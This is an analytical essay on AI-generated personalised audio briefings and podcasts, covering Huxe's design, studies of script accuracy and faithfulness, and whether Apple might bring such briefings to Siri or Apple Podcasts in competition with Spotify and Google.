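Xu and colleagues tested how well language models write podcast scripts, using 800 requests and an AI model as judge. GPT-5.1, the best performer overall, scored 95.5 out of 100 for following instructions but only 69.6 for script quality. It did worst on depth and value, scoring 28.6 out of 45. Stronger models have come out since, but the gap suggests that producing a script with the requested length and format is much easier than giving it worthwhile content.

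Personalised audio can also be less tailored than it seems. For *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a media scholar gave NotebookLM very different texts, including papers from a Norwegian faculty board, a Norwegian joke and a blog post in African American Vernacular English. The podcasts seemed customised but all followed the same template. This supports Martin's point that writing for a single listener takes extra steps, though nobody appears to have run the same test on Huxe.

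### Voices and interruptions

Once the script exists, the system assigns a voice to each part. PodAgent matches each role to a voice from a library of analysed speech samples. Text-to-speech software then produces the audio, often by generating each speaker's turns separately and joining the recordings. A reply made this way can sound as if the speaker hadn't heard the question.

*FireRedTTS-2* (2025) describes a model that uses the preceding turns to match the tone of each reply to the conversation. It handled three-minute dialogues with four speakers, and its developers adapted it to two podcast hosts using about 50 hours of recorded dialogue. The model works sentence by sentence, which makes editing easier and should also help with interruptions, since the software can stop after any sentence and change what comes next.

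To handle an interruption, the software has to detect that the listener is speaking, stop the audio and save its place. It then transcribes the question, uses a language model to answer from the script and its sources, and resumes where it left off. Menon and colleagues combined existing tools for most of this, including a small model that predicts when a speaker has finished. They report an average response time of 300 milliseconds, about as fast as people reply in conversation.

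People often pause to think in the middle of a sentence, which makes it hard for voice software to tell when they have finished. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes a bot that was supposed to fall silent whenever the other person spoke. Its speech detection could not reliably tell a pause from the end of a turn, and several participants felt that the bot was interrupting them. Huxe's microphone button, which TWiT describes, avoided part of the problem by marking where a question began, but the software presumably still had to judge where the question ended.

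Menon and colleagues also tested whether a podcast should interrupt the listener. They assigned 36 students to a version that waited for questions or one that regularly stopped to ask what they had learned. Students who got the prompts rated their version as less attractive and scored no better on the test. The experiment was small and covered only one philosophy lesson, but it offers some support for Huxe's choice to keep talking until the listener wanted to speak.

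### A five-minute briefing

Suppose Ana has a dentist's appointment at nine and a project meeting at two. Her landlord has emailed about a plumber's visit, and she follows news about a rail strike. All the figures in this example are illustrative and none comes from Huxe. At 150 words a minute, a five-minute briefing has room for 750 words, which the software might divide like this:

| Part | Words | Minutes | Factual claims |
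|---|---|---|---|
| Two calendar events | 150 | 1 | 6 |
| Email from the landlord | 150 | 1 | 5 |
| Rail strike | 450 | 3 | 14 |
| Whole briefing | 750 | 5 | 25 |

The software fetches the two events and the email, searches the web for the strike and puts the dentist appointment first because it is soonest. It writes a script, divides it between two voices and starts playing the audio. During the third minute, Ana asks whether her own line is running. The hosts stop while the software looks for the answer in the articles it found. One host replies, and the programme continues from the next sentence.

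A claim is anything that could be wrong, such as a time, a name or the number of cancelled trains. If each of the 25 claims independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. About two briefings in five would then contain a mistake, and Ana would have only about an 8% chance of hearing no mistakes in a working week. For 95% of briefings to be free of mistakes, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being right.

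Real errors tend to cluster. If the software confuses this week's strike with last year's, most of the news segment will be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more briefings with no mistakes but makes the faulty ones worse.

Some claims are also harder to get right than others. Software can copy an appointment time straight from the calendar, but it has to find, compare and summarise news. If each of the 11 claims about Ana's own affairs were 99.9% reliable and each of the 14 about the strike 97%, the briefing would have about a 65% chance of containing no mistakes, and nearly all the risk would come from the news. But Ana would probably mind a wrong time for the dentist more than a wrong number of trains.

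### Measured accuracy

Nobody seems to have measured how often Huxe was wrong. Leo Laporte, who interviewed Martin for TWiT, said he hadn't noticed anything false in the app. His co-host Paris Martineau replied that errors are hard to spot unless the listener already knows the answer. Her objection applies to most favourable reviews of similar apps.

The largest study of a related task, answering questions about the news, is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Some 31% had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems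 with accuracy.

An answer with 11 claims, each 98% likely to be right, would be entirely right about 80% of the time. If a typical answer made about 11 claims, the reliability assumed for Ana's briefing would roughly match the EBU's accuracy figure. But the journalists did not count claims, and the EBU's 20% includes only major problems.

The evaluation took place in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit published with the study, so the percentages describe models that are now well out of date. The study also covered assistants answering questions rather than programmes written to be heard. The sourcing problems may be worse in audio, because people listening while they do something else can't glance at a link.

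The Washington Post's experience is a closer match. In December 2025 it introduced Your Personal Podcast. OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) explains that the podcast chooses topics from a person's reading history on the Post's site and lets listeners change the topics and the synthetic hosts. Within days, the news site Semafor reported mistakes and invented quotations in the podcasts (*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*).

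The Post knew of problems before the launch. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* describes an internal review in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

These percentages are not error rates, because the review was meant to collect as many problems as possible and testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. Scripts could presumably fail for their tone as well as for false statements. Even so, at most about a third of the scripts met a newspaper's standard, although the Post could draw on its own edited articles while Huxe often searched the open web. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the product was still in beta (an unfinished public test) and that the Post would keep publishing it.

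*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) measured how closely generated scripts keep to their sources. Several language models turned about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents into conversations between a host and an expert. GPT-4o then rated every turn from 1 (no support in the document) to 5 (full support). Its own scripts scored highest, averaging 3.89. A second model, Qwen, also judged GPT-4o's scripts better than its own.

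A script can be true and still get a low score. In one example, NotebookLM discussed a famous AI paper from 2017 and mentioned ChatGPT, which came out five years later. The remark was true but had no basis in the paper. The ratings are only a moderately good guide, since their correlation with human ratings was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may stay closer to their sources.

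Dutta and colleagues then added a small model that checked each turn as the script was written. When it flagged a turn, the main model rewrote it before continuing, so that later turns would not build on the mistake. On 40 documents reserved for testing, GPT-4o's average score rose from 4.2 to 4.4 for familiar kinds of document and from 4.0 to 4.4 for unfamiliar ones. The checker still missed some errors because it was much better at recognising sound turns than unsupported ones.

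Martin described Huxe's editorial step as comparing sources with one another, which can expose an outdated or disputed report. A script may still misstate a correct source, and catching that error requires checking the script against the source. Her remark about cross-checking for factuality might cover this too, but she didn't go into detail.

### What could move to another company

Huxe's code probably included the connections to email and calendars, the research and checking steps, and the player with its changing screen. If Apple received that code, it would still need models to run it. Unless Huxe's contracts allowed it to pass on its suppliers' models and voices, Apple would have to make its own agreements or use models it already had. Huxe could change models in about a day, so the rest of the app was probably fairly independent of them, which would help a new owner or licensee. But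 Apple's engineers would need longer than Huxe's team, who knew what a good briefing sounded like, to tell whether a replacement model worked well.

Prompts are easy to hand over because they are only text, but they become outdated quickly. Instructions that made up for a 2025 model's weaknesses may be unnecessary with a current model, or may make the result worse.

Huxe could pass its rules for ranking material to Apple in the same way, but not its listeners' data if it deleted that data as promised. General findings, such as the preference for two voices and the habit of listening first thing in the morning, could have survived the deletion. Martin has described both publicly, so Apple didn't need a licence to learn them.

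Anyone who used the app could see how its interface worked. Copyright generally protects an app's code and artwork, but not the idea of a screen that follows a conversation. A licence would let Apple reuse Huxe's designs directly, though Apple's designers could make their own.

Huxe's know-how would transfer only with the staff who have it. It includes what they learned about voices and scripts, as well as their views on what makes such a product trustworthy. According to AI Engineer, Martin thinks reliable summaries and visible sources should come before novelty. Huxe's public release did not fully meet that standard because it had no links to its sources.

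## The argument that the technology will reach Siri or Apple Intelligence

No commentator sets this argument out in full. Bergmann's remark that audio suits an assistant and AppleBülteni's confident list of uses both depend on something like it:

1. Huxe made spoken briefings from people's email and calendars.
2. Apple's software already holds that email and those calendars.
3. Siri is a voice product, and it would be better if it could speak at length and let the user interrupt.
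4. The deal gave Apple the means to build this.
5. So Apple will probably use Huxe's technology in Siri or Apple Intelligence.

Huxe certainly made such briefings. Their popularity among the app's users surprised Martin, though few people ever installed the app. The other steps in the argument need more checking.

### Email and calendars on Apple's devices

When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June, its examples included finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. Apple released the assistant on 14 September. It finds this information through the Spotlight index, a searchable record of what is on the device. MacRumors lists Mail, Calendar and Messages among the apps that supply data to the index. Apple Intelligence has also summarised emails in the Mail app since October 2024.

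Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer, and the Vision Pro headset. Recent Apple Watches can use it when a suitable iPhone is nearby.

Apple's software therefore holds the data, with some gaps. Other companies' apps appear in the index only if their developers connect them to Spotlight. If someone reads Gmail in Google's app and has never added the account to Apple Mail, their email is indexed only if Google has connected its app. Huxe, by contrast, asked for access to the accounts themselves.

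Searching is also easier than briefing, because a person who asks for a confirmation number has told Siri what matters. For a briefing, Siri has to pick three things out of sixty emails without a question to guide it. Apple may be working on this problem. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context*, describes code for a memory system covering a user's relationships, routines and health, with important parts still unfinished. Software that knew a user's routines would be better at choosing which email to mention at seven in the morning. It would also need more of the personal data that Apple spent years walling off (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*).

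Apple's access to the data makes a briefing easier to build, but it also means Apple has little use for the connections Huxe wrote to other companies' email and calendar services. Huxe needed them because it had no operating system of its own.

### The briefing Siri already gives

Siri has had a spoken briefing since iOS 14.2, released in November 2020. A user who asks "What's my update?" hears what Apple calls a Personal Update. 9to5Mac compared it to the daily briefing on Amazon's Echo speakers and said it covers weather, calendar events, travel times and reminders, followed by regional news. Apple's support page *Make Personal Requests on HomePod*, written before Siri AI, gives the same command. The command still seems to work in the rebuilt Siri, since techtiff's personal newsletter *Your iPhone Got the Promotion* recommends it to iOS 27 users.

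Most articles about Huxe overlook that Siri has had a spoken briefing for six years. An engineer who wanted to use Huxe's ideas would therefore have an obvious place to put them. But Apple hardly promotes the feature. Apple leaves it out of its current list of Siri and Apple Intelligence features, which includes even small features such as describing a calendar event in words and repairing weak passwords. Either Apple saw little demand for a spoken briefing, or the old one was too plain to advertise.

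Huxe's version went further, covering email and newsletters, researching the listener's interests, using two hosts and taking questions in the middle. Siri AI has some of the capabilities this requires. It can hold a conversation, and users can adjust its expressiveness and speaking speed, although the most expressive voices need newer hardware such as an iPhone 17 Pro. Apple doesn't say whether Siri AI can pause a five-minute programme to answer a question and then resume.

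Longer speech would help users most in a car, on a walk or in the kitchen, and Siri AI already works with CarPlay and AirPods. A person looking at a phone would usually do better with text, because the 750 words of a five-minute briefing take about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

Apple also increasingly offers information before users ask for it. Call Context can bring up a booking code from Mail when the user calls an airline, and Safari can monitor a web page and alert the user when a price changes. A briefing ready at breakfast would fit with these features.

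### Moving a briefing onto Apple's servers

Whether the deal gave Apple the means to build a better briefing depends partly on who accepted a job and whether Huxe handed over its source code, which nobody outside the deal knows. Even with the staff and the code, Apple would have to fit the software into a system designed quite differently.

Apple handles some AI requests on the device and sends the rest to its Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple promises that these servers do not store users' data or let anyone see it, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. A component called the system orchestrator coordinates the work using the Spotlight index and a toolbox of actions that apps can perform, both of which stay on the device.

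Apple hasn't described how a long briefing would work. For Ana, the listener with the dentist's appointment and the rail strike, it would have to go roughly like this:

1. Her iPhone finds the two appointments and the landlord's email in its own index.
2. The on-device model may be able to handle these alone. Comparing several articles about the strike and writing a five-minute script probably needs a larger model, so the phone encrypts the relevant text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute.
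3. The server model writes the script and returns it, and the server discards its copy.
4. The phone reads the script aloud.
5. If Ana interrupts, the server no longer has the script. The phone must send the relevant part again with her question, and must itself remember where she stopped.

Huxe's software connected to users' accounts and sent requests to models belonging to several other companies. Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes that difficult. When Apple introduced the system in 2024, it promised to publish the servers' software so that researchers could inspect it, and it designed iPhones to refuse to send data to a server running any other software. It also left out the remote access and general-purpose logging that engineers normally use to find faults in a cloud service.

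If Huxe's code saved the previous day's script on a server to avoid repeating it, Apple would have to move that record to the phone. It would also have to replace every call that passed a user's email to an outside supplier, and find new ways to trace errors. After enough such changes, rewriting the code is often quicker than adapting it. Apple could still reuse Huxe's prompts and ranking rules in a rewrite.

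Apple could avoid some of the difficulty by splitting the programme into shared and personal segments. A segment about a rail strike contains nothing private, so an ordinary server could make it once for thousands of listeners, and each phone could add the segments about the dentist and the plumber. This would be cheaper, but Apple would lose the script written for one person, which was much of what set Huxe apart.

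Cost matters even to Apple, which sets daily limits on Siri AI and other features that rely on its server models, and plans to charge for higher limits. According to 9to5Mac, most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, will include a larger allowance. A long briefing every morning would use up some of a free user's allowance. Apple might not mind, since people who came to depend on the briefing would have a good reason to subscribe.

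### Google's models and Apple's need for Huxe

The strongest objection to the argument is that Apple has little need for software from Huxe, a startup that closed, if it can already generate scripts and voices with technology from Google, the company behind Audio Overviews.

Apple and Google confirmed a multiyear deal on 12 January 2026. In a joint statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), they said Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models", Apple's own family of models. They did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

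SiliconANGLE's headline, *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini* (2026), describes Google's models as the base of the product. MacRumors is more careful, saying that Apple used the technologies behind Gemini to develop the next generation of its own models. That is closer to the joint statement, and it suggests that Apple decides what the models do.

Neither company has said whether the deal covers generated speech, and nothing published suggests that it includes any part of NotebookLM. Apple seems to have other ways to turn text into a convincing voice, though. Since 2025, Google has offered developers a Gemini model that can voice a script for two speakers, and Apple has its own speech engineers. Apple can also pass some requests to ChatGPT, an arrangement that *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* expected to continue alongside the Google deal.

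The reply is that a company that has a model must also design the product. Google had capable language models before it had Audio Overviews, and a small team led by Martin still had to work out that people would enjoy hearing two hosts discuss their documents. Huxe rented its models, so its advantage lay in what its staff knew about making a good briefing. Apple, which gets its models partly from Google, could use that knowledge as easily as Huxe did.

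This is a good reply, but it makes a better case for the hiring than for the licence. It explains why Huxe's designers and engineers would be useful to the Siri team, without giving any reason to think Apple put them there. Even if they joined Apple, they could be working on many other products.

### News that Siri can safely read aloud

News was the riskiest part of Huxe's briefing, and Apple has already had trouble summarizing news. In December 2024, Apple Intelligence condensed alerts from the BBC's app into a false notification that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back as an option in iOS 26 that September, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

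The episode came up again in TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content*, because Apple was by then negotiating for news directly. In August, MacRumors (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of multiyear agreements that would pay publishers whenever Siri AI used their work. AI companies more often pay a fixed fee for broad access. Apple had discussed a nine-figure budget. PhoneArena thought Apple wanted to make the iPhone a reliable source of news, which it "hasn't always been".

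On 30 November 2026, Apple announced its first partners, which included the BBC, the Associated Press, The Guardian, CNN and The Washington Post. Siri AI will draw on their past and current reporting to answer questions and will link to the sources it uses.

The BBC once complained about Apple's news summaries and now supplies Apple with reporting, which helps the case for a Siri news briefing. Siri AI will have permission to use recent reporting from known publishers, whereas Huxe often had to search the open web. But licensing that reporting doesn't ensure that summaries of it will be accurate. In 2024, Apple's software misrepresented accurate BBC alerts. The Washington Post's generated podcasts had the same problem, although they drew on the paper's own edited articles. Models have improved a lot since then, and errors are probably rarer.

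Links are also less useful to someone who is driving. Apple could save them in the Siri app, which already keeps past conversations, so that a listener could check a surprising claim after parking.

Audio briefings could also complicate payments to publishers. Apple's announcement refers to news "within Siri AI responses", and it is unclear from the published terms whether a five-minute programme counts as a response. If it does, 10 million people each hearing a daily briefing based on three articles would account for about 11 billion uses a year. A budget of $100 million a year, the smallest nine-figure sum, would then pay publishers less than one cent per use. These figures are illustrative, since Apple has not published a rate, but publishers might well want separate terms for a product that replaces the morning bulletin.

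Apple could leave out most of the news. A briefing on appointments, deliveries and urgent email would not involve publishers, and a mistake in it would reach only one person. It would also be much closer to Siri's existing Personal Update.

### Siri in 2027

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, the source of most of what outsiders know about Apple's plans for next year, reported on 8 November that Siri could begin to work "more like an agent" in 2027. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) explains that Siri AI answers one request at a time, whereas an agent pursues a goal through several steps, can work in the background and reports back later. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse already do this. According to Gurman, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, pressed the software chief, Craig Federighi, on the subject in a closed meeting.

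Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 28*, expects the change to arrive with that version of the iPhone's software, and thinks Apple is well placed because it has spent years building strong developer interfaces, such as App Intents, that let Siri access other companies' apps. Apple usually presents new versions in June. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) gives an earlier date for a smaller step. Apple's own job listings for work on a personal AI agent, which Pandey (2026) reported on 20 November in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, also provide some evidence.

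Audio briefings don't seem to be part of any of these plans. Gizchina also warns that Gurman's report relies on unnamed sources and that Apple has announced nothing.

The plans still support the Siri argument a little. To have a briefing ready at seven, software must read the user's email and the news beforehand. An assistant that waits for a request can't do that, but an agent that works in the background could. The agent would also need some way to report what it had done overnight. It could give a spoken summary, though a notification or a page of text is easier to build.

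However, Apple has a limited number of people who understand the new Siri, and the reports suggest that management wants them to catch up with Dots and Muse. Those products compete on finishing tasks, so work on a better morning briefing might have to wait.

### Languages and countries

Siri AI works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Apple Intelligence supports more languages, including German, Italian, Dutch and Turkish. A new briefing could therefore reach German speakers sooner as an Apple Intelligence feature than as part of Siri AI. Neither works in Czech, which supports Vránová's warning to her readers about a language barrier.

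A five-minute programme is harder to do well in any language than a short answer, because listeners tire of slightly wrong stress or stiff phrasing that they would forgive in a brief weather forecast. For each language, Apple would need good voices, natural-sounding scripts and enough local news. It has been adding publishers from several countries, but most of the partners it named in November publish in English.

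Siri AI's availability is also limited by region. At the end of November it was still missing from iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union, although it was available there on the Mac and Vision Pro, which few people use while commuting. In its account of the dispute, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the same law under which it had to report the Huxe deal, and says regulators rejected all its proposals for releasing the assistant safely. Gizchina reports that Apple plans to introduce Apple Intelligence in mainland China in December without Siri AI.

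None of this makes an English version less likely. Apple released Siri AI in English first and added the other five languages about six weeks later, and it could do the same with a briefing. But AppleBülteni told Turkish readers to expect the technology in Siri, and Siri AI doesn't yet support Turkish.

### From "could" to "probably"

The argument's premises are that Huxe made briefings, Apple has the data, Siri would benefit, and Apple has both the staff and the code. If these are all true, Apple could use the staff and code in Siri. To conclude that it probably will, one must also assume that Apple prefers this use to its other options and that the project will survive until release.

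Nearly the same argument could be made for Apple News or Apple Books. It is stronger for Siri, because Huxe's most personal feature was its email and calendar briefing, and Apple's users already ask Siri about their day. But Apple could use the technology in many ways, so even the strongest candidate isn't necessarily likely.

A rough estimate puts the chance that a briefing based on Huxe's technology will reach the public through Siri or Apple Intelligence by the end of 2027 at 14% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4), too low to call it probable. This assumes a 70% chance that at least one important member of Huxe's team joined Apple, a 50% chance that, if so, the person works on Siri or Apple Intelligence, and a 40% chance that, if both are true, a briefing drawing on that work is released by then. Another reader could reasonably choose higher figures, but the three would have to average nearly 80% to make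 the outcome more likely than not, and nothing Apple has disclosed supports that much confidence in any of them.

Including the possibility that Apple uses Huxe's code without its people would raise the estimate slightly. The estimate also leaves out less visible uses. A former Huxe engineer might improve how Siri handles interruptions or make it stop talking sooner, and no user would connect the change with Huxe. Such changes are more likely than a Huxe-style programme with two hosts, but much harder for anyone outside Apple to detect.

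Apple presented Siri AI in June, the day before it told the Commission about the Huxe deal, which it had not yet carried out. The features it showed therefore did not come from the deal, and it would be wrong to cite Siri AI's new voices as the deal's first result.

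## The argument that Apple Podcasts will generate audio to compete with Spotify and Google

Scott guesses that Apple may want AI features like Spotify's in its own Podcasts app, but doesn't specify which ones. At least four features would fit, and Huxe's work is much more useful for some than for others.

Apple Podcasts could make episodes on request. A listener would type "explain how tides work in ten minutes" and get an episode only they can hear. Huxe's DeepCasts did this, so most of what its team learned about research, scripts and paired voices would apply.

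A personal news feed would arrive without the listener asking for it, perhaps every morning, and cover subjects they follow. Huxe's stations and the news in its daily briefing came close to this. The briefing's email and calendar part seems to fit Siri better than a podcast app, because few people expect a podcast app to read their email, although Spotify has begun to offer this.

Listeners could also ask questions during an existing show, such as what a guest meant by a technical term. Huxe's hosts answered questions, but about scripts that Huxe's own software had just written from sources it still had. For someone else's two-hour interview, the software would have only a transcript. Huxe's experience would help more with pausing and resuming the audio than with finding the answer.

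Better search or recommendations would help people find shows that already exist. Podcasting Today's *Spotify adds podcasts to Prompted Playlist for personalised discovery* describes Spotify's feature, which turns a written request into a list of episodes and works in English in seven countries. Huxe tried to predict what each listener might come to like, but it had no catalogue of shows to search, so Apple would learn little from it about helping people find existing shows.

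Most of the speculation is about generated episodes, either requested one at a time or delivered daily. The argument is that Spotify and Google already offer generated audio, that listeners want it, that Apple will lose listeners without something similar, and that the Huxe deal gave Apple the means to catch up.

### Spotify's generated podcasts

Spotify's first well-known generated podcast was a novelty released at the end of 2024, in which two AI hosts discussed each listener's year in music. According to Google's *Listen to your first-ever 2024 Spotify Wrapped AI podcast, built with NotebookLM* (2024), Spotify used the technology behind Audio Overviews.

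In May 2026 Spotify added Save to Spotify, a tool for storing personal podcasts made by an AI agent from any company, according to MacRumors' *Spotify Now Plays Personal Podcasts Generated by Your AI Agent* (2026). The user installs the tool on a computer and asks the agent for an episode, which the agent then saves to the user's Spotify library. One use Spotify suggests is a weekly philosophy course drawn from the user's notes and saved articles, with pauses for thought.

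Two weeks later, at an event for investors, Spotify (2026) announced that it would generate episodes itself. Premium subscribers can write a request for a Personal Podcast, choose a voice and have a new episode made every day or week. Each episode is private and links to related shows in Spotify's catalogue. Subscribers get a fixed number of credits a month and can buy more, which suggests the cost of making each episode matters to Spotify, as it did to Huxe.

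The closest product to Huxe is Studio, a desktop app that makes podcasts from a person's inbox and calendar. Spotify's *Meet Studio* gives two examples, a short programme at 6:30 every morning and an audio guide to Tokyo that draws on emailed bookings and saved maps. An outside AI provider processes the user's messages, much as Huxe's suppliers did. Unlike Huxe's phone app, Studio can run scheduled episodes only when the computer is on.

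Scott wrote that Huxe closed one day after Spotify unveiled its AI podcasts. *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down* (2026), a news report from May, gives the same timing and describes Spotify's feature as already released. Both points seem to be wrong. A German press notice from Spotify (2026) dates the investor event where it unveiled the podcasts to 21 May, the same date as Huxe's closing notice, and Spotify planned to release Personal Podcasts only in June. The event can't have prompted the closure unless Huxe's team decided within hours, though the team could have seen Save to Spotify two weeks earlier.

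### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Google has several audio products, but none is a podcast app. Audio Overviews is still part of Gemini Notebook, according to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*. In February 2026, Google added a simpler feature to Google Docs, a spoken summary of a document that usually lasts less than a few minutes. Google suggests using it to catch up on notes before a meeting (Google, 2026).

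Daily Listen is closer to a news podcast. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Daily Listen Labs* reports that Google described it as a personalised audio experience with episodes of five minutes or less and prominent links to the stories. The Decoder's *Google's AI-powered 'Daily Listen' feature creates personalized podcast summaries in Discover feed* warned that the episodes, like other AI summaries, could contain made-up facts. Google has since added a Daily Brief to Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its assistant, so that people can talk through their day. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) lists it beside a tool for managing an inbox by voice.

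| Product | What it draws on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify Personal Podcasts | A written request, general knowledge, listening history, and any text, PDFs or links the user adds | Eligible Premium users in the US, with release planned for June 2026 |
| Studio by Spotify Labs | Listening history and, with permission, email, calendar, notes and the web | Some adult Premium users in certain countries, on a Mac, as a research preview |
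| Save to Spotify | Whatever the user's own AI agent can reach | Eligible Free and Premium users worldwide, with usage limits during the beta |
| Google Audio Overviews | Sources the user uploads | Users of Gemini Notebook |
| Google Docs audio summaries | One document, including its tabs | Google Workspace customers |
| Google Daily Listen | Topics the user follows in Search and the Discover feed | At launch, US users who switched it on in Search Labs |

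Amazon's product is Alexa Podcasts, which Failory mentions in its account of Huxe's failure. OpenAI seems to have no direct equivalent. Its nearest product is ChatGPT Pulse, which at its launch in September 2025 researched topics for a user overnight and presented the results as cards to read. But somebody could use an OpenAI agent to make an episode for Spotify's library, so OpenAI can take part without a podcast product of its own.

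Apple's rivals do offer generated audio, though much of it is experimental or limited to certain countries. Of these companies, only Spotify has put generated episodes beside ordinary podcasts in a major listening app. Google's products compete more directly with Siri.

### Whether listeners want it

At an event meant to impress investors, Spotify said that the response to Save to Spotify had been strong and that demand for personalised audio was growing. It gave no user numbers. The people who responded were also unusual, since they had an AI agent and were willing to install a command-line tool, which users operate by typing instructions. Less technical listeners may not share their enthusiasm, though the trouble these users took suggests that they wanted the feature.

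Huxe's founders drew their own evidence from the early prototype, which made images and video as well as audio. In TechCrunch's *Former NotebookLM devs' new app, Huxe, taps audio*, Martin said that people liked making audio on different topics and often opened the app at set times, for a daily brief or for news while getting ready. But these users had already chosen to try an AI assistant, and the finding compares generated audio with generated images and video. Apple would need to know how generated audio compares with the podcasts people already play.

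YouTube (2026) reports that more than a billion people watch podcasts there each month, and its Premium subscribers watched over 800 million hours of them in April 2026. Generated episodes could replace some of these programmes, such as summaries of the morning's news, but people spend much of that time with hosts they like, and an AI voice is a poor substitute for them.

Usage figures for AI assistants can also overstate the demand for generated audio. Google reports that more than a billion people use the Gemini app every month and that 63% of users talk to it. These people don't object to a synthetic voice, but asking a question aloud is a different habit from listening to a five-minute programme.

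Surveys of listeners would help only if the questions described a specific kind of podcast. A person asked about "AI podcasts" may imagine a useful morning summary or a fake celebrity interview. People also tend to express interest in free things they never use. A better measure is how many people who generate one episode are still generating them a month later. Spotify and Google can count this, but neither included it in its announcements. Sales of extra credits for Personal Podcasts would be better still, since they would show that some listeners value the episodes enough to pay.

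### What Huxe's closure shows about demand

Huxe's closure may suggest that demand for generated audio is weak, though it is no substitute for a survey of listeners. The app lasted less than a year even though it was free and its founders knew the field well.

However, a startup can close even when many people want its product. *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down* cites competition as a reason for the closure, as Failory did, and lists Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta and Spotify among the companies that had copied the feature NotebookLM made popular. This explanation assumes that the feature was worth copying. It would be odd for so many large companies to add a feature that nobody used, although they do copy each other's mistakes.

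Spotify could also reach far more people than Huxe. It had 306 million Premium subscribers by October 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*). If Spotify offered Personal Podcasts to all of them and only one in a thousand used the feature, it would have 306,000 users, more than ten times Huxe's roughly 29,000 Android installs. None of them would need to install another app or connect a new account. A level of interest too low to support a startup could therefore be enough to justify a feature in Spotify.

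Huxe's closure is still some evidence that demand was weak. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 85% of startups like Huxe close within two years when demand is weak, and 60% close even when demand is strong, because of rivals, costs or a good job offer. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that demand was strong should then lower that to about 41% (60 ÷ 145) on learning that Huxe had closed. This modest drop would be even smaller if Apple's interest in the staff helped to bring about the closure.

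Huxe's slow growth is better evidence about demand than its closure, because growth depends more directly on what users do. But the slow growth may also reflect how few people had heard of the app. Oboe, from the co-founders of the podcasting company Anchor, and a startup called Sun are still pursuing the idea, and both are trying to build an audience for educational audio.

### What Apple could lose

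Apple earns relatively little from podcast listeners in its app. The app is free, and Apple doesn't charge podcasters or their hosting companies for distribution. It takes a share of paid subscriptions to shows, and it planned to start charging advertising networks for some video ads later in 2026. Spotify depends on podcasts much more. Spotify (2026) reports in its *Investor Day Recap* that podcasts are in their second year of profit and that it wants to sell more add-ons to its keenest users.

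Apple could lose more through music. Someone who subscribes to Spotify Premium for a morning briefing also gets Spotify's songs, and may then stop paying for Apple Music. That would give Apple a reason to offer generated briefings, but it could offer them in Siri or the Music app just as well as in Podcasts.

Listeners who get into the habit of starting the day with Spotify may also gradually stop opening Apple Podcasts. The first app a person opens in the morning has a good chance of playing the next thing they hear, and Spotify's generated episodes direct listeners to shows in its own catalogue. But switching between free apps takes a few seconds, and many people use more than one, so Apple could probably wait for evidence of this shift before responding.

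Apple's recent behaviour suggests that it responds to rivals once a format has an audience. More than 500 million people have streamed a video podcast on Spotify, and YouTube's audience is larger. In February 2026, Apple announced a much better video player for its Podcasts app, to arrive that spring (Apple, 2026). Generated episodes have no comparable audience yet, or at least no company has reported one.

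### Other people's shows

Apple designed its video podcasts around the companies that already host and sell them. Acast, ART19, Omny Studio and SiriusXM supported the format at launch. Podcasters keep control of their material and can insert new video ads, including host-read ads, into old episodes. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, promised to put creators "in full control of their content and how they build their businesses". Apple could still generate programmes that compete with its suppliers, as Spotify does, but it would have to explain how that fits with Cue's promise.

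The AI features already in Apple Podcasts make other people's shows easier to use. Apple creates chapters automatically and has transcripts of more than 125 million episodes in 13 languages. Spotify also offers transcripts and automatic chapters, and in May it began answering questions about whatever is playing, for Premium users on phones in the United States, Sweden and Ireland. Apple could build the same feature on its transcripts, and its language models should be good enough to answer most of the questions. Of the four features that "AI in Apple Podcasts" might mean, question answering would require the smallest change to what Apple already does.

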